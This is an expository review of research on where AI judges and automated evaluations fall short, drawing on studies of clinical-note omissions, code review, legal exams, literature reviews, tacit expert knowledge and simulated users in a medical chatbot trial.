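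More reasoning alone improved the judge's score on omissions, but less than checking each fact separately did. On a held-out set of pairs, the plain judge scored 0.57. It scored 0.67 with more reasoning and 0.63 when given the list of facts but asked for one overall score. Checking each fact separately gave 0.79.

How the system combines the answers also affects how many omissions it catches. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a cut-off on this percentage can barely separate them. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, such a cut-off caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

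Even the best method missed most omissions. In 57 cases, the note still mentioned the omitted fact somewhere else, usually under a different heading. The longer procedure caught none of these omissions, and the single call caught 4. The longer procedure was also poor at spotting added or altered content, so it needs to be used alongside an ordinary judge.

The rates in the table do not carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the longer procedure and 44% for the single call. After the team reset its threshold, the single call caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

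The results may also not generalize. The longer procedure closely resembles how the team built the test, which may favour it. A doctor reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method had given which answer and agreed with the longer procedure every time, but that doctor is one of the authors. A Gemini-family judge was also much worse on omissions than on added content, but one simple design using it caught about 20% of omissions with fewer than 4% false alarms. The weakness therefore depends partly on the model's ability, and newer models may reduce it.

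### Faults that span several turns

A customer asks an ordering agent for the total for her flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm her order. Whether the agent responds correctly depends on what it proposed three turns earlier.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for such faults in a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns, and an AI judge scored them. People then read the conversations along with the agent's tool calls. In one batch, they identified nine recurring problems, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, the system's pass-or-fail check failed none, while people confirmed 23 defects.

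The judge's rubric covered whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the reply. It had no category for keeping track of the cart, respecting the confirmation step, recovering from a misunderstanding or handling allergies. Those four areas accounted for 15 of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed across all batches.

The judge could also note a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. By the researchers' keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge had filed 113 of them under brand voice. In one such case, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway.

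The rubric explains why the judge mislabelled these problems, but not why the check failed none of the 100 conversations. The check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so even a perfect rubric would not have changed its results. The 100 conversations include the batch with the nine problems, so the two problems caught in that batch were probably found through the judge's log of low scores.

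Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detected the defects but the system discarded its observations. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they didn't check whether the judge's notes described the same defects that people confirmed. The notes mentioned a possible bug in 57% of conversations. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 80, one marked defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The reviewers may have missed some defects, but many of the judge's notes could equally have been false alarms.

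The judge may also have missed some of the cart errors because it lacked the input needed to catch them. The human reviewers read the agent's tool calls, while the judge scored the conversation and did not compare quoted prices with the contents of the cart.

The researchers propose adding the missing categories, connecting them to the pass-or-fail check, and showing the judge how the cart changed at each turn. They haven't tested any of these changes. They expect that adding categories alone would improve the labels more than it would help the judge detect faults across turns.

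Their study also covers what a reader can infer from an automated defect rate. A standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

where specificity is the share of sound items that the check passes. If a check reports defects in 10% of conversations, has a recall of 0.2 and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%. But a check that never responds to quality has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula gives 0/0. Its report of no defects is compatible with any true rate at all.

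### Specialist errors

*Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that IBM uses to assess AI-written COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many business systems still depend on. A language model wrote 100 programs with several deliberate errors in each, and experts confirmed the errors. The judges typically missed errors such as failing to check whether an operation succeeded or using a file before opening it.

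The judges alone found about 45–53% of the errors. The team had written a simple checker that searches code for more than 30 kinds of error that experts had seen judges miss. When the judges' prompts included the checker's findings as hints, the judges found between 63% and 94% of the errors, depending on the judge and the wording of the prompt.

These percentages depend on how the team counted errors. Nobody knew the exact number, so the team counted every error that either the checker or the unaided judge had found. This leaves out errors that both missed, so the judges' real recall could be below 45%. It also means that combining the checker's list with the unaided judge's list would score 100%, more than any judge with hints. Compared with that combined list, a judge with hints gives better explanations, because the checker produces only short messages while the judge can describe why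 an error matters.

However, judges with hints repeated only 45–70% of the issues they had raised without them, perhaps because the hints drew their attention elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the high coverage reported for the best judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reportedly found 94% of all errors with hints but repeated only 67% of its earlier findings. If those findings made up about half of the total, its coverage could not have exceeded about 85%. The team probably counted issues differently in the two analyses. Either way, developers can avoid losing findings by also running the judge once without hints and keeping both sets of results.

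The judges had all of the code, so they missed errors mainly because of limited ability. COBOL is rare in training data, and several of the errors were omissions, which judges find hard to spot. But COBOL also relies on business conventions that few people have documented. For errors involving those conventions, the judges arguably did lack evidence, and the checker helped because experts had written down what they knew.

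### Weak substance behind fluent prose

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public procurement, and its entrance exam requires candidates to write a legal judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the exam under the same time limits as people. The official committee and a GPT-4o judge both marked the models' work.

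| Author of the legal judgment | Total from the committee (of 100) | Total from the AI judge (of 100) | Committee's mark for use of law (of 30) | AI judge's mark for use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three while the AI judge passed them comfortably. The committee and the AI judge were much closer on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and the AI judge gave 8 to each. Committee members said that GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling until they read it carefully.

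The judge had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis but apparently failed to use them, so neither the rubric nor missing input explains the gap. Karp and colleagues did not test a fix.

This small study used an old AI judge and only three texts. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of the errors, such as citing a provision that doesn't exist, are matters of fact.

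*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, did hide the authors' identities. It asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew. Across about 3,000 comparisons, human drafts ranked first on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. A Qwen3-235B judge rated 500 of the comparisons and ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten overall, with GPT-5.2 first.

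The researchers think the judge mistook AI-like fluency for quality. Its failure was narrower than the ranking of human drafts suggests, because in the published ratings it ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. A team using this judge would have done fairly well at choosing between AI systems but would have reached the wrong answer about whether AI reviews were as good as human ones.

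A second AI judge would not have reliably exposed the mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen on about 75% of the overall verdicts, while Qwen agreed with the experts on 61%. The experts agreed with one another on 86%, so differences in taste alone don't explain Qwen's lower agreement with them.

The experts could look up the cited papers, while the judge saw only the two drafts. This may explain part of the disagreement about support for claims. Missing input cannot explain the disagreement about structure, because the judge could see the full structure of both drafts.

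Newer judges do better. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely each judge's overall ranking matched the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Qwen scored 0.47, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on support for claims.

Examples of expert judgment helped all the AI judges. The researchers gave each judge up to six earlier comparisons, chosen for similar topics or structure, and the experts' verdicts on them. They also provided research gaps taken from human-written reviews. Overall scores rose to 0.79 for Qwen, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen reached only 0.63.

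The ranking has only ten entries, so much of Qwen's improvement could come from moving the human drafts up. The examples may have taught the judges what makes a review useful, or merely that experts prefer drafts that look human. Testing the judges only on pairs of AI-written reviews would help separate these explanations.

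## What do practitioners know that no record contains?

IBM's COBOL checker helped AI judges because experts had already written down the mistakes they look for. Practitioners in most fields have never made such a list. Some have had no reason to, and others may be unable to say what they look for. Whether anyone can pass their knowledge on to an AI judge depends largely on which of these applies.

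### Why knowledge goes unwritten

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or notice but can't fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) started from skills such as cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi's best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*.

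Polanyi thought expert judgment worked the same way. A medical student can memorise the symptoms in a textbook and still not recognise the disease at the bedside. People know a friend's face at a glance, but any description they give of it would also fit many strangers. He thought this happens because an expert relies on the details while attending to the whole, and tends to lose sight of it when turning to the details one by one.

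He thought such knowledge could be studied. Researchers can analyse a skilled movement and identify some of its parts, which may help with training. But instruction can't put the parts together for learners, who still have to discover how to do that themselves.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". People can easily state this knowledge. Somebody knows that a certain machine stands idle half the day, and a shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. But there is too much of this knowledge to collect, and it changes daily. Statistics also lump together things that differ in ways that matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision, though he added that this person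 also needs information about the wider situation.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* knowledge is unsaid for no deep reason. Its holder may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that somebody else needs it.
- *Somatic* knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know how other road users behave.

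In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins writes that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". In his example, a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, so an expert who says "I just know" could be drawing on any of them.

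### Could a judge acquire it?

Most of Hayek's examples are relational in Collins's sense. So is the furniture shop's knowledge that its supplier is slow, which one sentence in the judge's prompt would cover. But the developer doesn't know to ask about spare legs, and the warehouse staff don't know that anyone is judging replies about those legs. Somebody would also have to change the sentence when the supplier speeds up.

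An AI judge's lack of bodily skill matters mainly when experts use that skill to inspect something, as when a doctor taps a patient's chest and judges by the sound and feel. Sensors may record part of what the doctor notices.

Collective knowledge is the hardest to assess. In law, two opposing answers can both be good, so Salinas et al. (2026) argue that evaluators should compare AI answers with the latent professional standards that experts endorse. In *GroundWork* (2026), a study of experts analysing arguments with the help of a language model, participants weighed evidence by its authority, recency, credibility and fit to the context. The criteria that mattered differed by field. A developer can copy such criteria into a rubric, but the list doesn't specify how much a recent weak source should count against an old strong one.

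Language models give some reason to doubt Collins's pessimism. They learn from an enormous amount of what communities have written, including arguments about what is acceptable, and may pick up standards that nobody set out as rules. Collins allowed for such surprises and said that the book contained no prophecy.

Polanyi's argument is also about what people can *tell*, and a machine can learn from examples without being told anything. Software has learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, although no one has put into words how people do it. Something similar may have happened when the rankings of AI judges moved closer to those of experts after Zhao and colleagues showed the judges a few of the experts' earlier verdicts on literature reviews. So a judge may not need a written account of what experts know, but it does need some record of their judgments, which often doesn't exist.

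### Code that passed the tests but not the maintainers

Software is a good place to look for such knowledge. Automated tests check whether code works, but a project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, also care about things that no test covers.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts a model's solution as correct if the solution passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know how many of the passing solutions a maintainer would accept.

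METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published counts imply that 265 of the changes had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR used those 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 problems.

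The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, but didn't know who or what had written each change. They either accepted each one or requested revisions, and gave their main reason for not accepting it. Their usual automated checks weren't available, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the changes themselves, which favoured the AI models.

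Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average score from maintainers was 24.2 percentage points lower than their average score from the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

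The 68% comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. At the low end, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still substantial. The gap also appeared in all three projects. METR found weaker evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this trend mostly disappeared when the team looked only at models that were the best available when released.

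The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes fell into three main groups:

- The change did not properly solve the problem or had bugs.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of faults differed by model. Poor code quality was the only fault in many more of Claude 4 Opus's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

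METR doesn't take the gap as evidence of a fundamental limit on AI, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, including poor code quality and departures from project standards.

Maintainers may also have guessed which changes were AI-written and judged them more harshly as a result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept test-passing changes without further explanation. When the change reorganised code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated an AI-written version lower than a human-written one, and only 21 rated it higher. Hiding the author is meant to prevent this bias, but AI-written code often has a recognisable style. Maintainers could also have remembered some of the human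 changes, since their projects had already merged them.

The automated grader in METR's study was a test suite, not a language model. A test suite checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, while an AI judge can read the code and comment on its style. The study therefore shows that the maintainers used criteria the tests left out, but not that an AI judge would miss them too. It also doesn't show that the maintainers' knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense, since they could give reasons when METR paid them to.

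Maintainers often give no reason for rejecting a change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output and found that they had closed most of them without comment or review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed pull requests from AI agents in which a third of the rejections had no visible rationale. The public record therefore offers many verdicts for training a judge but far fewer explanations.

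### Can AI reviewers do what the tests could not?

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the study with newer models. Its *Notes*, where it publishes such work, listed no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. Other researchers have since tested AI reviewers on code that passes automated checks, but none of these tests is a direct replication.

The study closest to METR's question uses Mathlib, a shared library of more than 1.9 million lines of computer-checked mathematics. A program verifies every proof, so reviewers concentrate on other matters, such as whether a theorem is general enough to reuse and fits the rest of the library. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes that had all passed the automated checks. They labelled a version "ready" if it was accepted into Mathlib, and "not ready" if its author later revised it or it was never accepted.

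OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, judged 500 versions of each type. It could search the library and had summaries of Mathlib's written guidelines on naming, style and documentation. It also received automated diagnostics and the author's description of the change. Codex approved 92% of the ready versions but recognised only 12% of those that were not ready, for a balanced accuracy of 52%. With just the code and the guidelines, it had recognised slightly more of the unready versions (14.6%), so the extra written material did not help.

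Codex's numerical scores were slightly more informative than its verdicts, so part of the problem was that it approved nearly everything. In random pairs of one ready and one unready version, the ready one had the higher score about 61% of the time.

Mathlib's reviewers may know something that their guidelines leave out, but the study can't establish this because Xie and colleagues did not give human reviewers the same material. Some authors may have revised a version that was already good enough. The benchmark also deliberately withheld the discussions in which reviewers explained what they wanted, and without them experienced reviewers might have done badly too.

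In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested newer reviewers, three Claude 5.5 models, on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the team classed 55 as wrong, mainly because they failed stricter tests.

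Raising the models' effort setting helped, but both models still accepted about half of the wrong changes. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 went from 78% to 51%.

The correct answers in this study came from tests based on the official fix, not from maintainers. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the description of the problem may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The developers who wrote the official fix had decided on that behaviour, and the reviewers saw neither the fix nor the stricter tests. More effort cannot reliably recover a decision like that. When Shen and colleagues removed these 32 changes, the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically supported, though only 23 wrong changes were left to show it. (Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI model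 review code.)

Maintainers can write down much more than they usually do if someone gives them the time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark, launched in June 2026, for which more than 20 open-source developers set coding tasks from their own projects and defined what would make a solution acceptable. They spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the resulting rubrics cover project conventions as well as correct behaviour. This suggests that a good deal of maintainers' knowledge is relational and that recording it takes a lot of time. Writing down standards for every future change to a project would be harder, because each of these rubrics covers a single task whose author could think through in advance what might go wrong.

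A shared rubric can also help people agree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, human reviewers of code fixes agreed poorly at first (kappa = 0.307) and much better once they had one. The rubric may still have missed things that individual reviewers knew, because people who follow the same list can agree even if it leaves something out.

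### When the missing fact is what the reader already knows

An AI judge may have the whole text and still be unable to determine whether any of it will be new to the intended reader. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 study, compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. The simple version used a single prompt. The structured version used several steps, including identifying hidden assumptions, looking for what the documents left out and arguing against the model's own conclusions. The study used 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

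AI judges consistently preferred the structured analyses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored them 16–32% higher than the simple ones, and judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 favoured them by smaller margins. The preference didn't come from the rubric, because judges from two model families still chose the structured analysis 96% of the time when the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only which analysis was better.

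Four experts compared the simple and structured analyses without knowing which was which, and they disagreed. Two preferred the simple analyses because they were more concrete and kept closer to the facts. One preferred the structured analyses for the depth of their inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had given the structured analyses their biggest advantage for bringing out hidden assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple analyses thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

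According to the researchers, specialists leave things out of their writing because their readers already know them. A model that finds these unstated assumptions will tend to tell experts what they already know, but an AI judge will reward it for insight.

This is plausible, but four experts in three fields can't show what experts in general prefer. The AI judges may have been right for a different audience, since a newcomer to hand surgery might learn a lot from an explanation of the field's assumptions. A developer could tell the judge who the reader is, and a model trained on much of a field's literature may be able to predict what specialists find obvious. This evidence about readers is probably easier to supply than the reasons behind an unexplained rejection.

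### Testing whether experts have extra information

To find out whether experts have useful information that a model's input lacks (*side information*), researchers need to compare the experts' judgments with what happened afterwards. Disagreement between experts and an AI judge doesn't prove that the experts know more, because the experts may be inconsistent. METR's study used the maintainers' decisions as the standard, so its results can't show whether those decisions predicted anything else, such as later bugs.

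Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this. Let X be the information available to the algorithm, Ŷ the expert's prediction and Y the outcome. If the expert adds nothing, then

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

In words, once you know X, the expert's prediction gives no further information about the outcome. The test looks for evidence against this statement in four steps:

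1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can see.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the expert's errors after the swaps, and repeat the procedure many times.
4. Work out how often the swapped predictions did at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert had used only X, swapping the two predictions in a pair would help as often as it hurt. If swapping nearly always makes the predictions worse, the expert must have used something outside X to tell the two cases apart.

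Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin level. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

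In the table, a patient "needed admission" if one of these things happened.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
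| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The swap test showed that the doctors were using information beyond the nine facts, even though they were less accurate than the score at most thresholds. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the two patients' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because in the rest both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The swap increased errors in 42 of the 44 pairs and reduced them in 2. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the split should have been about even.

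Experts can add information and still be less accurate than an algorithm, because accuracy also depends on how they use what they know. Suppose 100 patients look identical to an algorithm and 40 of them need admission. The algorithm's most accurate option is to send everyone home, which is right for 60 patients and wrong for the 40 who need admission. A cautious doctor admits 90 patients, including all 40, and sends home 10 who are fine. She is right for only 50 patients. But if she had chosen those 10 at random, about 4 of them would have needed admission, so she can identify some safe patients whom the algorithm cannot distinguish from the rest.

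Experts can also lose accuracy by using the shared information crudely. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on X and on a private fact U. The algorithm uses the exact value of X, while the expert notices only whether X and U are each high or low. If the loss of precision is large enough, the algorithm predicts more accurately, even though only the expert knows anything about U. Combining the two could in principle do better than either alone, and a later section covers how to do so.

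The result shows that the doctors knew something outside the nine facts, but not that this knowledge was tacit or even unrecorded. Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. A doctor can ask about them, but for many patients they are probably also in the medical record, so the information is missing only from the score.

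The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to receive urgent treatment than a similar patient at home, which would make the decision to admit look well informed. At these hospitals a separate specialist usually decided on treatment. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the specialist mostly saw patients the emergency doctors had admitted.

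The test would be difficult to apply directly to an AI judge that reads long texts, because two conversations are almost never identical. Alur and colleagues point out that X can instead be the algorithm's own prediction. A developer could pair outputs that the judge scored the same, collect experts' verdicts on them, and check whether swapping the verdicts within each pair makes them less accurate at predicting a later outcome, such as a complaint or a reported bug. If it does, the experts' verdicts contain information that this judge's scores lack, though a better judge might have found it in the text.

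## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

The emergency doctors already had their extra information when they made their decisions, so a researcher could in principle have asked them for it. But the furniture shop's customer can't explain how she misread a reply until she has read it. To get this kind of evidence before release, developers can recruit people to try a system or have a language model play the user. The model can only predict how people would react, and its accuracy is limited by what it has learned about them.

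### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a user. Its developer writes a prompt describing a person, what that person wants and how to behave, then connects the model to the system under test. The two exchange messages until the simulated user stops or reaches a limit. The system under test receives the messages but not the prompt.

Some developers invent their simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives each one a persona, a scenario and a hidden goal meant to draw out harmful behaviour. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts profiles from recorded sessions of people working with an agent on things like apps and games. Each profile covers what the person wanted, their constraints and preferences, their manner, and when they would consider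 the job done. The simulated user sends the person's real opening message, then writes its own messages, because a new agent won't respond exactly as the original one did.

Many simulated users also rate the system afterwards, which makes them AI judges as well. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of tools that decide how urgently patients need care, GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, its simulated patient and the judge. If GPT-5.2 writes a question that patients would find confusing, a simulated patient based on the same model may well understand it, and the judge may see nothing wrong. (The study also collected human ratings.)

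Researchers have built user simulators since the mid-1990s because real conversations are expensive and difficult to collect, according to *PSI-Bench* (2026). Privacy also makes real conversations harder to collect. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with human actors because real patients' conversations are hard to obtain. Simulation also lets developers rerun the same test on every new version of a system. It can be very cheap, depending on the model. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) puts the cost of 100 valid conversations at $0.11 with a small model trained for the purpose and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

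### A medical experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the same test with real and simulated users. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do about it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant dealt with up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. For each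 scenario, participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
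| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using the models, but the published figures imply that even the control group succeeded less than half the time.

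The chatbots had no detectable effect on whether participants chose the right care, which probably matters more to a patient than identifying the condition. Participants using a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, so the gap between the models alone and participants using them was much smaller than it was for identifying conditions.

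### Where the answers were lost

Some of the loss happened before the models could respond. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that the first message in 16 of them left out necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

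The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling Australia's emergency number, and others focused on a minor detail in the user's message.

By the end of the conversations, the models had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, 26 percentage points less than when they worked alone. The share fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers, because about half or more of those whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. The participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

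An AI judge reading the transcripts could catch the wrong emergency number. With the doctors' list, it could also check whether a relevant condition had come up, much as the researchers did when they had GPT-4o extract the conditions from each conversation. To identify the missing symptoms, it would also need the scenario. A developer can attach the scenario in a test, but in real use only the patient knows the symptoms. Even without it, a good judge might notice that the chatbot never asked where the pain was.

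Participants gave their answers after the conversation, so the judge could not see the final and largest loss. A transcript in which the chatbot names the right condition looks like a success whether or not the participant takes notice. The judge might predict that a layperson would struggle to choose from an unranked list, but the transcript alone doesn't show which participants did.

People who read the transcripts also have to guess at some of this. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used criteria designed for doctors to assess the longest conversations from two of the scenarios. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

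### Simulated patients and exam questions

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
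| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop on conditions at most, and none of the drop on choice of care.

The simulation was poor at identifying the scenarios that people find difficult. If it had done this well, developers could correct for its scores being too high. When the simulated patients' accuracy on choice of care was 10 points higher in one scenario than another, real participants' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For accuracy on conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios.

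The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. This is partly because the set-up was simple and used one model and one prompt for every patient. Real participants differed in what they mentioned, what they asked and how far they trusted the answers.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how participants would do. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question includes all the relevant facts, and the model's answer is scored directly, so the exam doesn't test either of the steps where participants went wrong.

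The participants weren't ill, which limits how far the human results apply to real patients. Someone in pain doesn't need a written description of their symptoms and has more reason to act on good advice, though fear might make them worse at explaining themselves. The participants earned £2.25 each, less per conversation than the GPT-5.6 Sol simulator costs, but recruitment took nearly eight weeks and the payments don't include the researchers' time.

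### Would current models do better?

The experiment used models from 2024, and no published trial appears to have repeated it with human users and current models. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better or whether the gap between the two would widen.

A much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its registry record lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published.

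Other recent studies test newer systems without users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test had forced the tool to pick from four options and stopped it from asking questions, unlike a normal conversation. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both exam-style prompts and messages like those a patient might write. The patient-style messages are more realistic, but they still can't show what a patient would do with the reply.

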